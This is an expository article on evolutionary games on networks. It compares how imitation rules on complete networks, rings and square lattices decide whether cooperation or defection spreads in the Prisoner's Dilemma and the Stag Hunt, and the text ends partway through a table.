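# Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt on networks: when copying better-paid neighbours leads to cooperation, defection or lasting fluctuation

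## The games, the network and the copying rules

Evolutionary games on networks are mathematical models of how behaviour spreads among individuals who each meet only some of the others. Each individual, or agent, has a fixed set of contacts in the network. In every round it either cooperates or defects, collects a payoff from each contact, and may then copy the choice of a contact that earned more. Agents don't plan ahead or remember earlier rounds. Depending on the payoffs, the shape of the network and the copying rule, cooperation spreads to every agent, disappears, or persists alongside defection. Biologists use these models to study how helpful behaviour can survive natural selection (copying then stands for reproduction). Economists and sociologists use them to study conventions and social dilemmas, and physicists have done much of the simulation work.

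### Four games on one plane

The game between two contacts has four payoffs. When one agent defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator earns S, the "sucker's" payoff. Two cooperators earn R each, and two defectors earn P each. For two players deciding what to do, only the relative spacing of these numbers matters, so theorists usually set R = 1 and P = 0 and let T and S vary. For example, a common textbook Prisoner's Dilemma has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Subtracting 1 from each payoff and halving the result gives T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = -0.5, which leaves the players' preferences unchanged.

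Every such game is then a point on a plane with T along one axis and S along the other. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, map the part with T between 0 and 2 and S between -1 and 1, which falls into four unit squares with one game in each. The games differ in their Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice while the other stays put. Leaving aside equilibria in which players randomise, the squares look like this:

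| Game | T | S | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | below 1 | above 0 | both cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | below 1 | below 0 | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Snowdrift | above 1 | above 0 | one cooperates and the other defects |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | above 1 | below 0 | both defect |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two suspects apart and offer each a lighter sentence for incriminating the other. Each does better by talking, whatever the other does, but if both talk, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. In the Stag Hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, hunters can bring down a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. In Snowdrift (or Chicken, or Hawk-Dove), two drivers are stuck at either end of a blocked road. Each would rather the other did the shovelling, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Harmony has no dilemma, because cooperating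 gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. This four-way division is still in use, for example in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, a 2026 paper on learning agents that compares strategies across the same four games.

In the simplest version of the Stag Hunt, a hare is worth the same whatever the others hunt, so T = P. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, also uses the name for cases where a hare hunter does slightly better when the others hunt stag, because there is less competition for hares. Network studies extend the name to larger effects, with values of T up to 1. Near that limit, someone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag earns almost as much as each of two successful stag hunters.

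In *Individual strategy update and emergence of cooperation in social networks*, Roca, Sánchez and Cuesta (2012) describe two threats to mutual cooperation, greed and fear. Greed is present when T is above 1, because defecting against a cooperator then gives a higher payoff than cooperating. Fear is present when S is below 0, because a cooperator who meets a defector then does worse than if both had defected. The Stag Hunt has only fear, Snowdrift has only greed, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. When S is negative, raising T above 1 therefore adds greed and turns a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

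Take S = -0.4, and suppose a player believes that the other will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating brings p + (1 - p)S on average, and defecting brings pT. Cooperating is the better choice when p is above

threshold = -S / (1 - S - T).

The threshold is 0.44 at T = 0.5, 0.67 at T = 0.8 and 1 at T = 1. At T = 1.2, cooperating is not the better choice even if the other player is certain to cooperate. The payoffs change smoothly as T passes 1, but above that value mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

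In the Stag Hunt, a choice is risk-dominant if it has the higher expected payoff when the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. With p = 1/2, the expected payoff is (1 + S)/2 for cooperating and T/2 for defecting, so defection is risk-dominant when T is above 1 + S. For S = -0.4, the switch comes at T = 0.6, so cooperation is risk-dominant at T = 0.5 and defection at T = 0.8. Mutual defection is risk-dominant in only half of the Stag Hunt square, although writers, including Roca and colleagues, often call it *the* risk-dominant equilibrium of the game.

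### From Axelrod's clusters to the weak Prisoner's Dilemma

The idea that who meets whom might help cooperation survive is older than the network models. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that a small cluster of newcomers who cooperate with those who cooperate back can invade a population of defectors, or "meanies", provided that the newcomers meet one another often enough. These newcomers could remember past encounters and retaliate. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May modelled agents without memory on a square lattice. Each agent's strategy was either to always cooperate or to always defect, and it copied the strategy of its best-paid neighbour. Cooperation still survived in clusters. Many researchers concluded that networks promote cooperation in general, but Roca and colleagues dispute this because the result depends on the copying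 rule.

Nowak and May also simplified the game by setting S = P = 0 and keeping a single free number, T = b, with b above 1. Many later studies adopted this version, known as the weak Prisoner's Dilemma. It is weak because an agent facing a defector earns 0 whatever it does, so the only reason to defect is greed, not fear. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a 2007 review by Szabó and Fáth, points out that a cooperator paired with a defector is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in addition to mutual defection, since the cooperator gains nothing by switching.

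On the plane, the weak Prisoner's Dilemma is the line S = 0 to the right of T = 1, which is the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. Its endpoint, b = 1, is the corner where all four squares meet. There an agent earns 1 from a cooperator and 0 from a defector, whatever it chooses. Lowering b further follows the border between Harmony and the Stag Hunt, so a study that varies b around 1 never enters the interior of the Stag Hunt. At an ordinary crossing between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, such as S = -0.4 and T = 1, the choice makes no difference against a cooperator, but cooperating with a defector earns 0.4 less than defecting. Nowak and May checked that a slightly negative S leaves the qualitative picture on their lattice unchanged. This supports setting S = 0 as a simplification close to the border, but gives little evidence about S = -0.4.

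### One round, step by step

Most simulations begin by making each agent a cooperator or a defector at random, usually with equal probability. Then the same cycle repeats.

1. Every agent plays the game with every one of its contacts. It makes the same choice towards all of them, so it cannot cooperate with friends and defect against the rest.
2. Every agent adds up its payoffs. Write k for its degree (its number of contacts) and n for the number of contacts that cooperated. A cooperator's total is n + (k - n)S, and a defector's total is nT.
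3. Every agent looks at the choices and totals of its contacts, and at nothing beyond them.
4. Every agent keeps its choice or changes it, according to an update rule.

Clusters matter because of step 1. A defector earns the most when its neighbours cooperate, so its payoff falls if they copy it, whereas a cooperator's payoff rises when its neighbours copy it.

Step 4 is where models differ most. Write A for the agent's own total and B for the total of a contact.

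Under imitate-the-best, the rule Nowak and May used, the agent copies the choice of the contact with the largest B if that B is greater than A, and otherwise keeps its own. The rule is deterministic except for ties. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) breaks these by picking one of the tied contacts at random, which matters only if they made different choices.

Proportional imitation needs less information. The agent picks one contact at random and never copies it if B is no greater than A. If B is greater, it copies with

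probability = (B - A) / (K × [max(1, T) - min(0, S)]),

where K is the larger of the two agents' degrees. The denominator is large enough to keep the probability from exceeding 1. Large gaps in earnings therefore lead to quick copying and small ones to slow copying. The rule also goes by the name of replicator rule, after the equation that it reproduces in a large population where everyone meets everyone. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011) describes it as the best-performing kind of imitation, for the individual and for the population. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, add a qualification: the economist Karl Schlag proved its optimality under particular limits on what agents know.

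The Fermi rule allows mistakes. The agent again picks one contact at random, and copies it with

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(-β(B - A))).

The agent copies the contact with probability one half if the two earned the same, and with a lower but nonzero probability if the contact earned less. The parameter β sets how strongly the difference in earnings affects this probability. Near β = 0 every decision is close to a coin toss, while at large β the agent nearly always copies a richer contact and almost never a poorer one. Physicists call 1/β the noise or temperature. Doubling every payoff has the same effect here as doubling β, so values of β are hard to interpret without knowing the payoffs.

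Under best response, an agent chooses the action that would have earned it the higher payoff against what its contacts just did. The belief threshold above applies, with p now the share of contacts that cooperated. At S = -0.4 and T = 0.8, an agent cooperates if more than two thirds of its contacts did. Unlike a copying agent, it can take up an action that none of its contacts is using. In some versions, an agent revises its choice only with a certain probability in each round.

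In simultaneous updating, all agents revise their strategies at once, based on the same round. One-at-a-time updating instead draws a random agent to revise while the others keep their strategies, and in a population of N agents, N such revisions are equivalent to one round. Szabó and Fáth regard simultaneous updating as natural for species with separate generations or a breeding season, and one-at-a-time updating as closer to most economic and social life.

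### Five agents

A five-agent network illustrates the rules. Agents 1, 2 and 3 are all contacts of one another and form a triangle. Agent 3 is also linked to agent 4, and agent 4 to agent 5, which gives the triangle a tail. Agents 1, 2 and 3 start as cooperators (C), and agents 4 and 5 as defectors (D). S is -0.4, and all agents update simultaneously by imitate-the-best.

| Agent | Contacts | Round 1 choice | Round 1 total | Round 2 choice | Round 2 total |
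|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | C | 2 | C | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | C | 2 | C | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | C | 1.6 | C | 3 |
| 4 | 3, 5 | D | T | C | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4 | D | 0 | D | T |

In round 1, agent 3 loses 0.4 to agent 4 but earns 2 inside the triangle. Its total of 1.6 beats agent 4's total at T = 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2, so agent 4 switches to cooperation. Agent 5 keeps defecting because its only contact, agent 4, defected in that round. In round 2, agent 5 earns T by exploiting agent 4, which earns 0.6. At T = 0.5, agent 5 copies agent 4, which earned more, and all five cooperate from then on. At T = 0.8 and T = 1.2, agent 5 earns more than agent 4 and keeps defecting. Agent 4 keeps cooperating because its best-paid contact is agent 3, a cooperator with a total of 3. The network then stays at four cooperators and one defector. Crossing T = 1 makes no difference in this case. The outcome changes at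 T = 0.6, above which agent 5 earns more than agent 4.

Proportional imitation leads to the same outcome at T = 0.5, but more slowly. At T = 0.8, agent 4 instead switches between cooperation and defection indefinitely. While cooperating, it earns 0.6. It sometimes compares itself with agent 5 instead of agent 3, and then copies agent 5's defection with probability 0.2/2.8, so its overall chance of switching to defection is about 1 in 28 per round. Once it defects, it earns 0.8 while agent 3 earns 1.6, so it eventually switches back. The triangle keeps cooperating because agent 3 always earns more than agent 4, and agent 5 keeps defecting because it never has a cooperating neighbour that earns more than it does. Agent 4 cooperates in about 73% of rounds at T = 0.8. It also keeps switching at T = 1.2, but cooperates in only about 31% of rounds.

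Under the Fermi rule, defection can spread into the triangle. At T = 1.2, if agent 3 picks agent 4 in round 1, it copies agent 4's defection with probability 0.40 at β = 1 and 0.02 at β = 10. Under best response at T = 1.2, all five agents defect after one revision. At T = 0.8 under the same rule, agent 3 earns 1.6 whether it cooperates or defects, so any increase in T makes it defect, and the rest of the triangle then follows.

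### How a run can end

These runs include all four long-run outcomes: all-cooperate, all-defect, a frozen mixture in which both actions persist and nobody switches, and a fluctuating mixture in which at least some agents keep switching. Under pure copying, all-cooperate and all-defect are absorbing states because once everyone takes the same action, there is nobody to copy the other action from. A small rate of random switching removes this property. Best response can also remove it, because best-responding agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma abandon all-cooperate immediately.

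Some patterns are not clearly frozen or fluctuating. On lattices with a deterministic rule, a few agents may switch strategies in a short repeating cycle while all those around them keep theirs. Szabó and Fáth group these "blinking" patterns with the frozen ones, although the switching agents are, strictly speaking, fluctuating.

They also write that every kind of imitation can eventually reach a uniform state in a finite population. This is true of the Fermi rule on a connected network, because when two contacts use different strategies, either can copy the other. It is false for proportional imitation, as agent 4 shows. Even where it is true, the waiting time can grow so fast with population size that no simulation will run long enough to reach the uniform state. A mixture that persists in a simulation may therefore be permanent or may just be disappearing very slowly.

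Published figures usually show only the average share of cooperators. For their 2009 review, Roca and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents for 10,000 rounds, averaged the share of cooperators over the last 1,000 rounds, and then averaged the results of 100 separate runs. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the agents cooperated in every run, or that half the runs ended with everyone cooperating and half with everyone defecting, which can happen in a Stag Hunt.

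### Who meets whom

Most of the literature uses five kinds of network. In the complete network, every agent is in contact with every other. In the ring, each agent has one contact on either side, or more in wider versions. The square lattice is a grid on which each agent has either four contacts (up, down, left and right) or eight (the diagonals too). Modellers usually join opposite edges of the lattice so that no agent sits on a border.

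The two lattices differ in clustering as well as in the number of contacts. Clustering is the share of pairs of an agent's contacts that are also in contact with each other. It is zero on the lattice with four contacts. On the lattice with eight, an agent's contacts form 28 pairs, and 12 of these are in contact, so clustering is 3/7, or about 0.43.

In a random network, chance determines which agents are linked, regardless of location. In the homogeneous form every agent has the same degree, while in the Erdős–Rényi form degrees vary moderately around an average. Triangles are rare in both when the network is large and the average degree is small. Roca and colleagues compared each lattice with a homogeneous random network of the same degree, which separates the effect of having a few lasting contacts from the effect of those contacts being linked to one another. By the usual approximations,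 two agents in a population of 10,000 are on the order of 100 steps apart on a square lattice, and between four and five steps apart on a random network of degree 8.

Scale-free networks have hubs, a few agents with very many contacts. The standard method for building these networks, by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, starts with a handful of linked agents and adds newcomers one at a time. Each newcomer links to a fixed number of existing agents, chosen with probability proportional to their degree, the number of links they already have. The share of agents with degree z then falls roughly as 1/z³, slowly enough for very large hubs to appear.

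On networks with unequal degrees, the convention R = 1, P = 0 can affect the outcome. When all degrees are equal, adding 1 to each of the four payoffs raises every agent's total by the same amount. This does not change the result under imitate-the-best, or under proportional imitation if its denominator scales with the spread of payoffs. When degrees are unequal, as Roca and colleagues note, the same addition favours well-connected agents. An agent with fifty contacts gains 50 and an agent with four gains 4, whatever either of them does.

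## Two cases solved exactly: everyone meets everyone, and a ring

For most networks, researchers have to simulate the copying process to learn how it ends. The complete network and the ring are simple enough to solve exactly.

### Everyone meets everyone

Let x be the share of cooperators in a very large population in which everyone meets everyone. Per encounter, a cooperator earns f_C = x + (1 - x)S on average, and a defector earns f_D = xT. The replicator equation gives the rate at which the share of cooperators changes:

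dx/dt = x(1 - x)(f_C - f_D).

Roca and colleagues derive this equation from proportional imitation. Suppose cooperators earn more. Defectors make up a share 1 - x of the population, and each picks a cooperator for comparison with probability x, then switches with a probability proportional to the payoff gap. Multiplying these three quantities gives the right-hand side of the equation, up to a constant that only sets the speed. No cooperator switches, because no defector earns more. If defectors earn more, the same product gives the rate of switching to defection. Random noise matters in practice only in very small populations.

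The direction of change depends only on the sign of the payoff gap, which is

f_C - f_D = S + x(1 - S - T).

In a Stag Hunt the gap is negative when cooperators are rare and positive when nearly everyone cooperates. It is zero at

x_e = S / (S + T - 1).

If the share of cooperators starts above x_e, everyone ends up cooperating, and if it starts below, everyone ends up defecting. The threshold x_e is the belief threshold from the two-player game, with the actual share of cooperators in place of the believed probability that the other player cooperates.

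With S = -0.4, cooperation therefore needs a starting share of cooperators above 44% at T = 0.5 and above 67% at T = 0.8. This threshold rises smoothly to 80% at T = 0.9, 98% at T = 0.99 and 100% at T = 1, the Prisoner's Dilemma line. Moving T from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore changes the outcome only for populations in which almost everyone cooperates at the start.

Imitate-the-best has the same threshold on this network, but the population settles on one strategy in a single round. Every agent can see the top earner, and all agents with the same strategy earn the same, so everyone adopts the better-paid strategy.

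In a finite population the threshold shifts slightly, because agents do not play against themselves. Colin Cooper, Martin Dyer and Velumailum Mohanaraj analyse this case for proportional imitation in *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs*. For 100 agents with S = -0.4, their payoff formulas imply that cooperation spreads if at least 46 agents initially cooperate when T = 0.5, or at least 69 when T = 0.8. The time until all agents play the same strategy grows only logarithmically with population size.

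The line T = 1 itself is exact only for large populations. Epperlein, Siegmund and Stehlík (2014), in *Evolutionary games on graphs and discrete dynamical systems*, consider a single defector among n - 1 cooperators who all imitate the best. They prove that the population returns to full cooperation exactly when T is below 1 and

n > 1 + (1 - S) / (1 - T).

At S = -0.4, this takes at least 4 agents when T = 0.5, at least 9 when T = 0.8 and at least 142 when T = 0.99. In smaller groups, each cooperator's loss to the one defector is larger relative to its total payoff.

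Snowdrift reverses the direction of change. Cooperators earn more than defectors when cooperators are rare and less when they are common, so the population moves towards x_e from either side. In the replicator equation, it then stays there. With 100 agents, S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, the balance falls at exactly 49 cooperators. Every agent then earns 73.5, so nobody has a better-paid neighbour to copy. At T = 1.51, the balance falls between 48 and 49, and the number of cooperators can't settle there because it must be whole. Cooperators earn more than defectors when there are 48 cooperators and less when there are 49, so the number keeps fluctuating around the balance.

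A population hovering around a mixture of strategies eventually reaches a uniform state, but only through a very large, unlikely fluctuation. Cooper and colleagues prove that the wait grows exponentially with the number of agents. They point out that earlier simulation studies had reported this mixture as permanent.

### The ring under proportional imitation

On a ring, cooperators and defectors form runs, which are unbroken stretches of agents with the same strategy. An agent's total payoff depends only on its strategy and its position in its run.

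| Position | Total | Total at S = -0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside a run | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperator at the end of a run | 1 + S | 0.6 |
| Lone cooperator | 2S | -0.8 |
| Defector inside a run | 0 | 0 |
| Defector at the end of a run | T | T |
| Lone defector | 2T | 2T |

An agent inside a run has the same strategy as both its neighbours, so copying changes runs only at their ends. It can lengthen, shorten or remove a run, but it cannot start a new one. Where two runs meet and each has at least two agents, the cooperator at the border earns 1 + S and the defector next to it earns T. Under proportional imitation, the lower earner sometimes copies the higher earner, which moves the border.

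This comparison is the same as the test for risk dominance, because each agent at the border has one cooperating and one defecting neighbour, the even split that the test assumes. Defection advances when T is above 1 + S, and cooperation advances when T is below it. With S = -0.4, the direction changes at T = 0.6, well inside the Stag Hunt, and not at T = 1, the boundary with the Prisoner's Dilemma.

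The payoffs also determine how fast the border moves. At T = 0.5, a border defector compares itself with the cooperator half the time, and then copies the cooperator with probability 0.1/2.8, so the border moves one step in the cooperators' favour about every 56 rounds. At T = 0.8 it moves one step in the defectors' favour about every 28 rounds, and at T = 1.2 about every 11. On a ring of 100 agents at T = 0.8, a single defector needs roughly 1,400 rounds to convert the other 99.

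Cooper and colleagues prove what happens from a random start on a ring of n agents, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows:

- If T is above 1 + S, everyone ends up defecting. Their theorem allows a time proportional to n, but the proof gives a time proportional to log n, because the longest run of cooperators in a random start is only about that long.
- If T is between (1 + S)/2 and 1 + S, everyone ends up cooperating, in a time at most proportional to n.
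- If T is below (1 + S)/2, everyone ends up cooperating in a time proportional to log n, or at most n on the line T = 2S.

The middle range, which contains T = 0.5, is slower because lone defectors do well there. At S = -0.4 and T = 0.5, a lone defector earns 2T = 1 while its neighbours earn 0.6, so a neighbour sometimes copies it. But two adjacent defectors earn only 0.5 each and start to switch back. If one switches before the other, a lone defector remains and the cycle repeats. The gap closes only when both switch in the same round. Based on the transition probabilities in the proof, this takes about 4,000 rounds on average for one gap at these payoffs. In the simulations that began with half the agents cooperating, cooperation was still slightly below 100% for some payoffs after 1,000 rounds, but was practically 100% by 10,000.

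The two dividing lines are exceptions, because agents at a border earn the same there. At T = 1 + S, a border between runs of at least two agents does not move. At T = (1 + S)/2, a lone defector earns as much as the cooperators on either side, so it can persist among them indefinitely. With S = -0.4, these frozen mixtures occur at T = 0.6 and T = 0.3, and any small change in T from either value removes them.

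The simulations also show that a small ring can reach outcomes the theorems rule out for a large one. Cooper and colleagues simulated 100 agents for 10,000 rounds, 100 times for each pair of payoffs. Where T was below 1 + S and a lone cooperator could not spread, starting with 10% cooperators led to full cooperation in about 60% of runs and full defection in 40%. At T = 0.5, a lone cooperator disappears, but two adjacent cooperators can spread if they have enough defectors on either side. A random start with 10% cooperators contains no adjacent pair about 40% of the time, which accounts for the runs that ended in full defection. With 25% cooperators at the start, more than 98% of runs ended in full cooperation. With 50%, the payoff plane split almost cleanly in two along the line T = 1 + S.

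The complete network splits at nearly the same line when half the agents start as cooperators, because a share of one half is again the even split in the definition of risk dominance. The agreement disappears with other starting shares. At T = 0.5 with 25% cooperators, everyone on the complete network ends up defecting, because 25% is below the threshold of 44%, while on a ring of 100 cooperation nearly always wins. At T = 0.8 with 75% cooperators, the complete network goes to full cooperation and the ring to full defection. On a large ring, the outcome depends on the payoffs at the border and hardly on the initial share of cooperators, so the ring does not favour cooperation as such.

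### The ring under imitate-the-best

The payoffs in the table stay the same under imitate-the-best, but an agent now looks at both of its neighbours before it decides. This protects a cooperator at the end of a run of three or more. That cooperator earns only 0.6, but its neighbour inside the run earns 2, so it copies the defector on its other side only if that defector earns more than 2.

At T = 0.5, cooperators still advance, because a defector at the end of a run earns 0.5 and sees a cooperator earning 0.6. Runs of defectors between growing runs of cooperators lose one agent from each end per round. Runs of even length disappear, while runs of odd length shrink to a single defector, which earns 1 against its neighbours' 0.6 and so never switches. Its neighbours do not copy it, because each has another neighbour earning 2. The ring freezes with isolated defectors separated by at least three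 cooperators, so at least three quarters of the agents cooperate. Proportional imitation removes these last defectors because a neighbour sometimes copies one, which leaves two adjacent defectors earning only 0.5 each.

At T = 0.8, no defector ever switches, since a cooperator next to a defector earns at most 0.6. Lone cooperators and pairs disappear in the first round because none of them has a neighbour earning 2. Runs of three or more cooperators stay unchanged, even beside a lone defector, which earns 1.6. In a long random ring with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, half of the cooperators belong to runs of one or two, so the ring stops changing after one round with 25% of agents cooperating.

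At T = 1.2, a lone defector earns 2.4, more than the 2 earned by a cooperator between two cooperators, so both of its neighbours copy it. The three defectors then stop spreading because the outer two each have only one cooperating neighbour and earn 1.2, while the cooperators beside them each have a neighbour earning 2. This first expansion shortens some runs of cooperators to one or two, and these disappear in the next round. From the same random start, 9/64 of the agents, or about 14%, are still cooperating when the ring freezes.

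With S = -0.4, the three calculations compare as follows.

| T | Everyone meets everyone | Ring, proportional imitation | Ring, imitate-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | all cooperate from above 44% | all cooperate | frozen, at least 75% cooperate |
| 0.8 | all cooperate from above 67% | all defect | frozen, 25% cooperate |
| 1.2 | all defect | all defect | frozen, 14% cooperate |

Crossing the line T = 1 now reduces the share of cooperators from 25% to 14% and leaves the mixture frozen. This effect is smaller than that of crossing the risk-dominance line at T = 0.6.

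Burger, van der Merwe and van Vuuren (2013), in *The evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma on a cycle*, prove the general result for the Prisoner's Dilemma. They set S to zero and let P vary. After rescaling to P = 0, their condition is T ≤ 2. When it holds, the frozen states are full cooperation, full defection, and every arrangement in which runs of cooperators have at least three agents and runs of defectors at least two. When T > 2, any start that includes a defector ends in full defection.

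They also derive a formula for the probability that some cooperation survives from a random start. It is about 57% for a ring of 20 agents and 98.5% for a ring of 100, and it approaches 1 as the ring grows. A longer ring has more places where a sufficiently long run can occur by chance, and one such run is enough. This probability does not measure how many agents cooperate, which in the example is still only about one in seven.

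Epperlein, Siegmund and colleagues prove in *Coexistence equilibria of evolutionary games on graphs under deterministic imitation dynamics* that every network, not just a ring, has frozen mixtures for some payoffs.

### Copying the better average

*Altruists, Egoists, and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model* (Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked, 1998) studies another copying rule on a ring. Each agent adopts the strategy with the higher average payoff among itself and its two neighbours. A cooperator (an "altruist" in the paper) gives each neighbour a benefit of 1 at a total cost of C to itself. In the notation used here, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1 - S, and the paper's main case, C below 1/2, corresponds to T below 4/3.

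Averaging helps cooperators because it also counts the unsuccessful defectors. At a border between long runs, the last defector earns T and the one behind it earns 0, so defectors average T/2. The cooperator across the border earns 1 + S. Cooperation therefore advances when T is below 2(1 + S), twice the critical value under proportional imitation. With S = -0.4 this limit is 1.2, so the Prisoner's Dilemma example is an exact tie. At T = 0.8, cooperation advances even though defection is risk-dominant.

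Eshel and colleagues contrast imitation with best response on the same ring, for which Ellison had shown that the risk-dominant choice takes over. A best-responding agent at the border considers only what each strategy would earn against its own two neighbours. An imitating agent at the border also sees how well each strategy does further inside its run, so risk dominance is not enough for a strategy to spread by imitation.

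For C below 1/2, Eshel and colleagues find that either everyone defects or at least 60% of agents cooperate. Surviving runs of cooperators have at least three members. Runs of defectors between them either stay at two or alternate between one and three. In the alternating case, called a "blinker", a lone defector does so well that both neighbours copy it, the new defectors then do badly, and both switch back in the next round. A blinker lasts only if both neighbours always switch in the same round. If agents revise only with some probability in each round, one neighbour eventually switches without the other, and the blinker settles into a stable pair of defectors.

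With rare random changes of strategy, the population of a sufficiently large ring spends almost all its time in states with at least 60% cooperators, because the number of simultaneous changes needed to eliminate cooperation grows with the size of the ring. Although a single defector thrives among cooperators, defectors remain confined to small groups. Three adjacent cooperators can spread through a population of defectors, though a single cooperator fails.

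This result is less secure when agents interact with their two nearest neighbours on each side. With C between 5/6 and 1, cooperation again survives rare changes. With C between 3/4 and 5/6, the population spends almost all its time in full defection as random changes become very rare. The lower cost lets shorter runs of cooperators survive, so defectors can sit closer together, and a sequence of single changes in the right places can then eliminate cooperation. Eshel and colleagues warn that such a sequence becomes less likely as the ring grows, and they leave open what happens on large rings.

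### A lone defector among cooperators

On the ring under imitate-the-best, a lone defector starts to spread at T = 1. The same calculation works on any network in which every agent has k contacts. Suppose everyone cooperates except one agent:

- The defector exploits all k of its contacts and earns kT.
- Each of those contacts earns k - 1 + S.
- A cooperator with no link to the defector earns k.

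A contact of the defector copies the highest earner it can see. If it has another neighbour that is not linked to the defector, that neighbour is a cooperator earning k, so the contact copies the defector exactly when kT > k, that is, when T > 1. The threshold for converting all the defector's contacts is exactly 1 only if each of them has such a neighbour. S does not affect this comparison, because neither the defector nor a cooperator with only cooperating neighbours earns it.

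The condition fails on the complete network because every cooperator is linked to the defector. Even the best-paid cooperator earns only k - 1 + S, so the defector can spread at values of T slightly below 1. This is why the minimum population sizes given earlier are needed.

A defector that fails to spread may still persist. It switches to cooperation only if its contacts earn more than it does, which requires k(1 - T) > 1 - S. Epperlein and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient for full cooperation to recover from one defector on any network where every player has the same number of contacts, k. With S = -0.4, the condition holds for T below 0.3 on the ring, below 0.65 with four contacts and below 0.825 with eight. At T = 0.8, a lone defector with four contacts therefore persists without spreading, while one with eight switches to cooperation.

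The test covers only the first round of an invasion. On the ring, the spread stops at three defectors when T is between 1 and 2, because the new defectors have fewer cooperators to exploit. In two dimensions, the spread also depends on the shape of the growing group of defectors.

A cooperator whose contacts all cooperate can keep them cooperating even when most agents defect. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, simulated the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with imitate-the-best on a random network of 10,000 agents with eight contacts each. The average share of cooperators was about 92% up to T = 1.1, then fell to 19% at T = 1.45 and to roughly 0.1% from T = 1.55. The clusters that survived at high T were almost all stars, the simplest being one cooperator with eight cooperating contacts. The centre earns 8 and each outer agent earns 1. A defector can convert an outer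 agent only by earning more than 8, which at T = 1.6 takes at least six cooperating contacts. Such defectors are rare when almost everyone defects. The star works like a run of three cooperators on the ring, where the middle one earns the maximum of 2 and both its neighbours copy it.

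## Square lattices: growing clusters and invading defectors

On a square lattice, agents in the interior of a large enough cluster of cooperators have only cooperating contacts. They earn the most a cooperator can, like the middle agent in a run of three on the ring. Cooperators near the edge copy them rather than the defectors next to them, unless a defector earns even more. Whether cooperation also spreads outwards depends on the payoffs along the border. All agents in this section imitate the best and update simultaneously, and they have eight contacts unless another number is given.

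### A straight border

Suppose cooperators fill the left half of a large lattice and defectors the right half. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating contacts (two in its own column, three in the column behind) and three defecting ones, so it earns 5 + 3S. A defector on the border has three cooperating contacts and earns 3T. The defectors further back earn nothing. A border defector therefore switches to cooperation when 5 + 3S is greater than 3T, that is, when

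T < 5/3 + S.

All border defectors are in the same position, so the whole column switches together and the front moves one step per round. *Games on Grids* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1999) gives the general condition for cooperators to advance: 5R + 3S > 3T + 5P. In the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the left side is 15 and the right side is 20, so cooperators do not advance.

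The cooperators do not retreat either. Each border cooperator has neighbours in the column behind it that earn 8, so it copies a defector only if 3T is greater than 8. A straight border therefore does not move when T is between 5/3 + S and 8/3.

With S = -0.4, cooperators advance when T is below about 1.27. A border cooperator earns 3.8, while a border defector earns 1.5 at T = 0.5, 2.4 at T = 0.8 and 3.6 at T = 1.2, so cooperators advance in all three cases, including the Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 1.2. On the ring, the same copying rule let cooperators advance only below T = 0.6. The limit is lower there because both agents at a border have one cooperating contact out of two, whereas on the lattice the cooperator has five out of eight and the defector only three.

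### What changes at T = 1

The front condition must be combined with the earlier test for a lone defector. At S = -0.4, a lone defector switches to cooperation if T is below 0.825, remains the only defector if T is between 0.825 and 1, and spreads defection if T is above 1.

Below T = 1, advancing fronts leave few defectors behind. When two fronts close a gap of odd width, they leave a line of defectors one agent wide. Each defector in the line earns 6T, and the cooperators beside it earn 3.8, so the line disappears at T = 0.5. At T = 0.8 the line shrinks only from its ends, where the last defector earns 5.6 and has a cooperating contact that earns 6.6. It therefore survives only if it has no ends, for example because it wraps all the way round the lattice.

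Above T = 1, the fronts still advance, but a lone defector no longer stays alone. At T = 1.2 and S = -0.4, it goes through a cycle of three rounds:

1. The lone defector earns 9.6, more than any cooperator. All eight contacts copy it, which makes a 3 × 3 block.
2. The corners of the block earn 6 each, and the cooperator diagonally beyond each corner earns 6.6, so the corners switch back. The four defectors between them keep defecting because their best-paid contacts are the corners, which defected in that round.
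3. A cross of five defectors remains. Its arms earn 6 each and have cooperating contacts that earn 6.6, so they switch back too. The centre keeps defecting because its best-paid contacts are the arms.

This returns the pattern to a lone defector. The number of defectors averages five over the cycle. For T between 1 and 1.04, the block shrinks to one defector in a single round, and the average is again five. Raising T above 1 therefore turns each isolated, frozen defector into a fluctuating group about five times as large, while cooperators still win along straight borders.

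This explanation of the line T = 1 applies only when S is above -2/3, because it requires fronts that can still advance there. At lower S, straight fronts stop advancing at some T below 1, inside the Stag Hunt region.

### How far the local counts predict simulations

The same kind of count gives a series of thresholds. If a cooperator is in contact with an interior cooperator, which earns 8, a defector with n cooperating contacts can convert it only if nT is greater than 8. A lone defector has n = 8, a defector at the end of a line has n = 7, one in the middle of a line has n = 6, and one at the corner of a large square block has n = 5. None of these conditions depends on S, which matters only for the last row of the table, where the front stops.

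| Event | S = 0 | S = -0.4 | Nowak and May, with self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone defector spreads | T > 1 | T > 1 | T > 9/8 |
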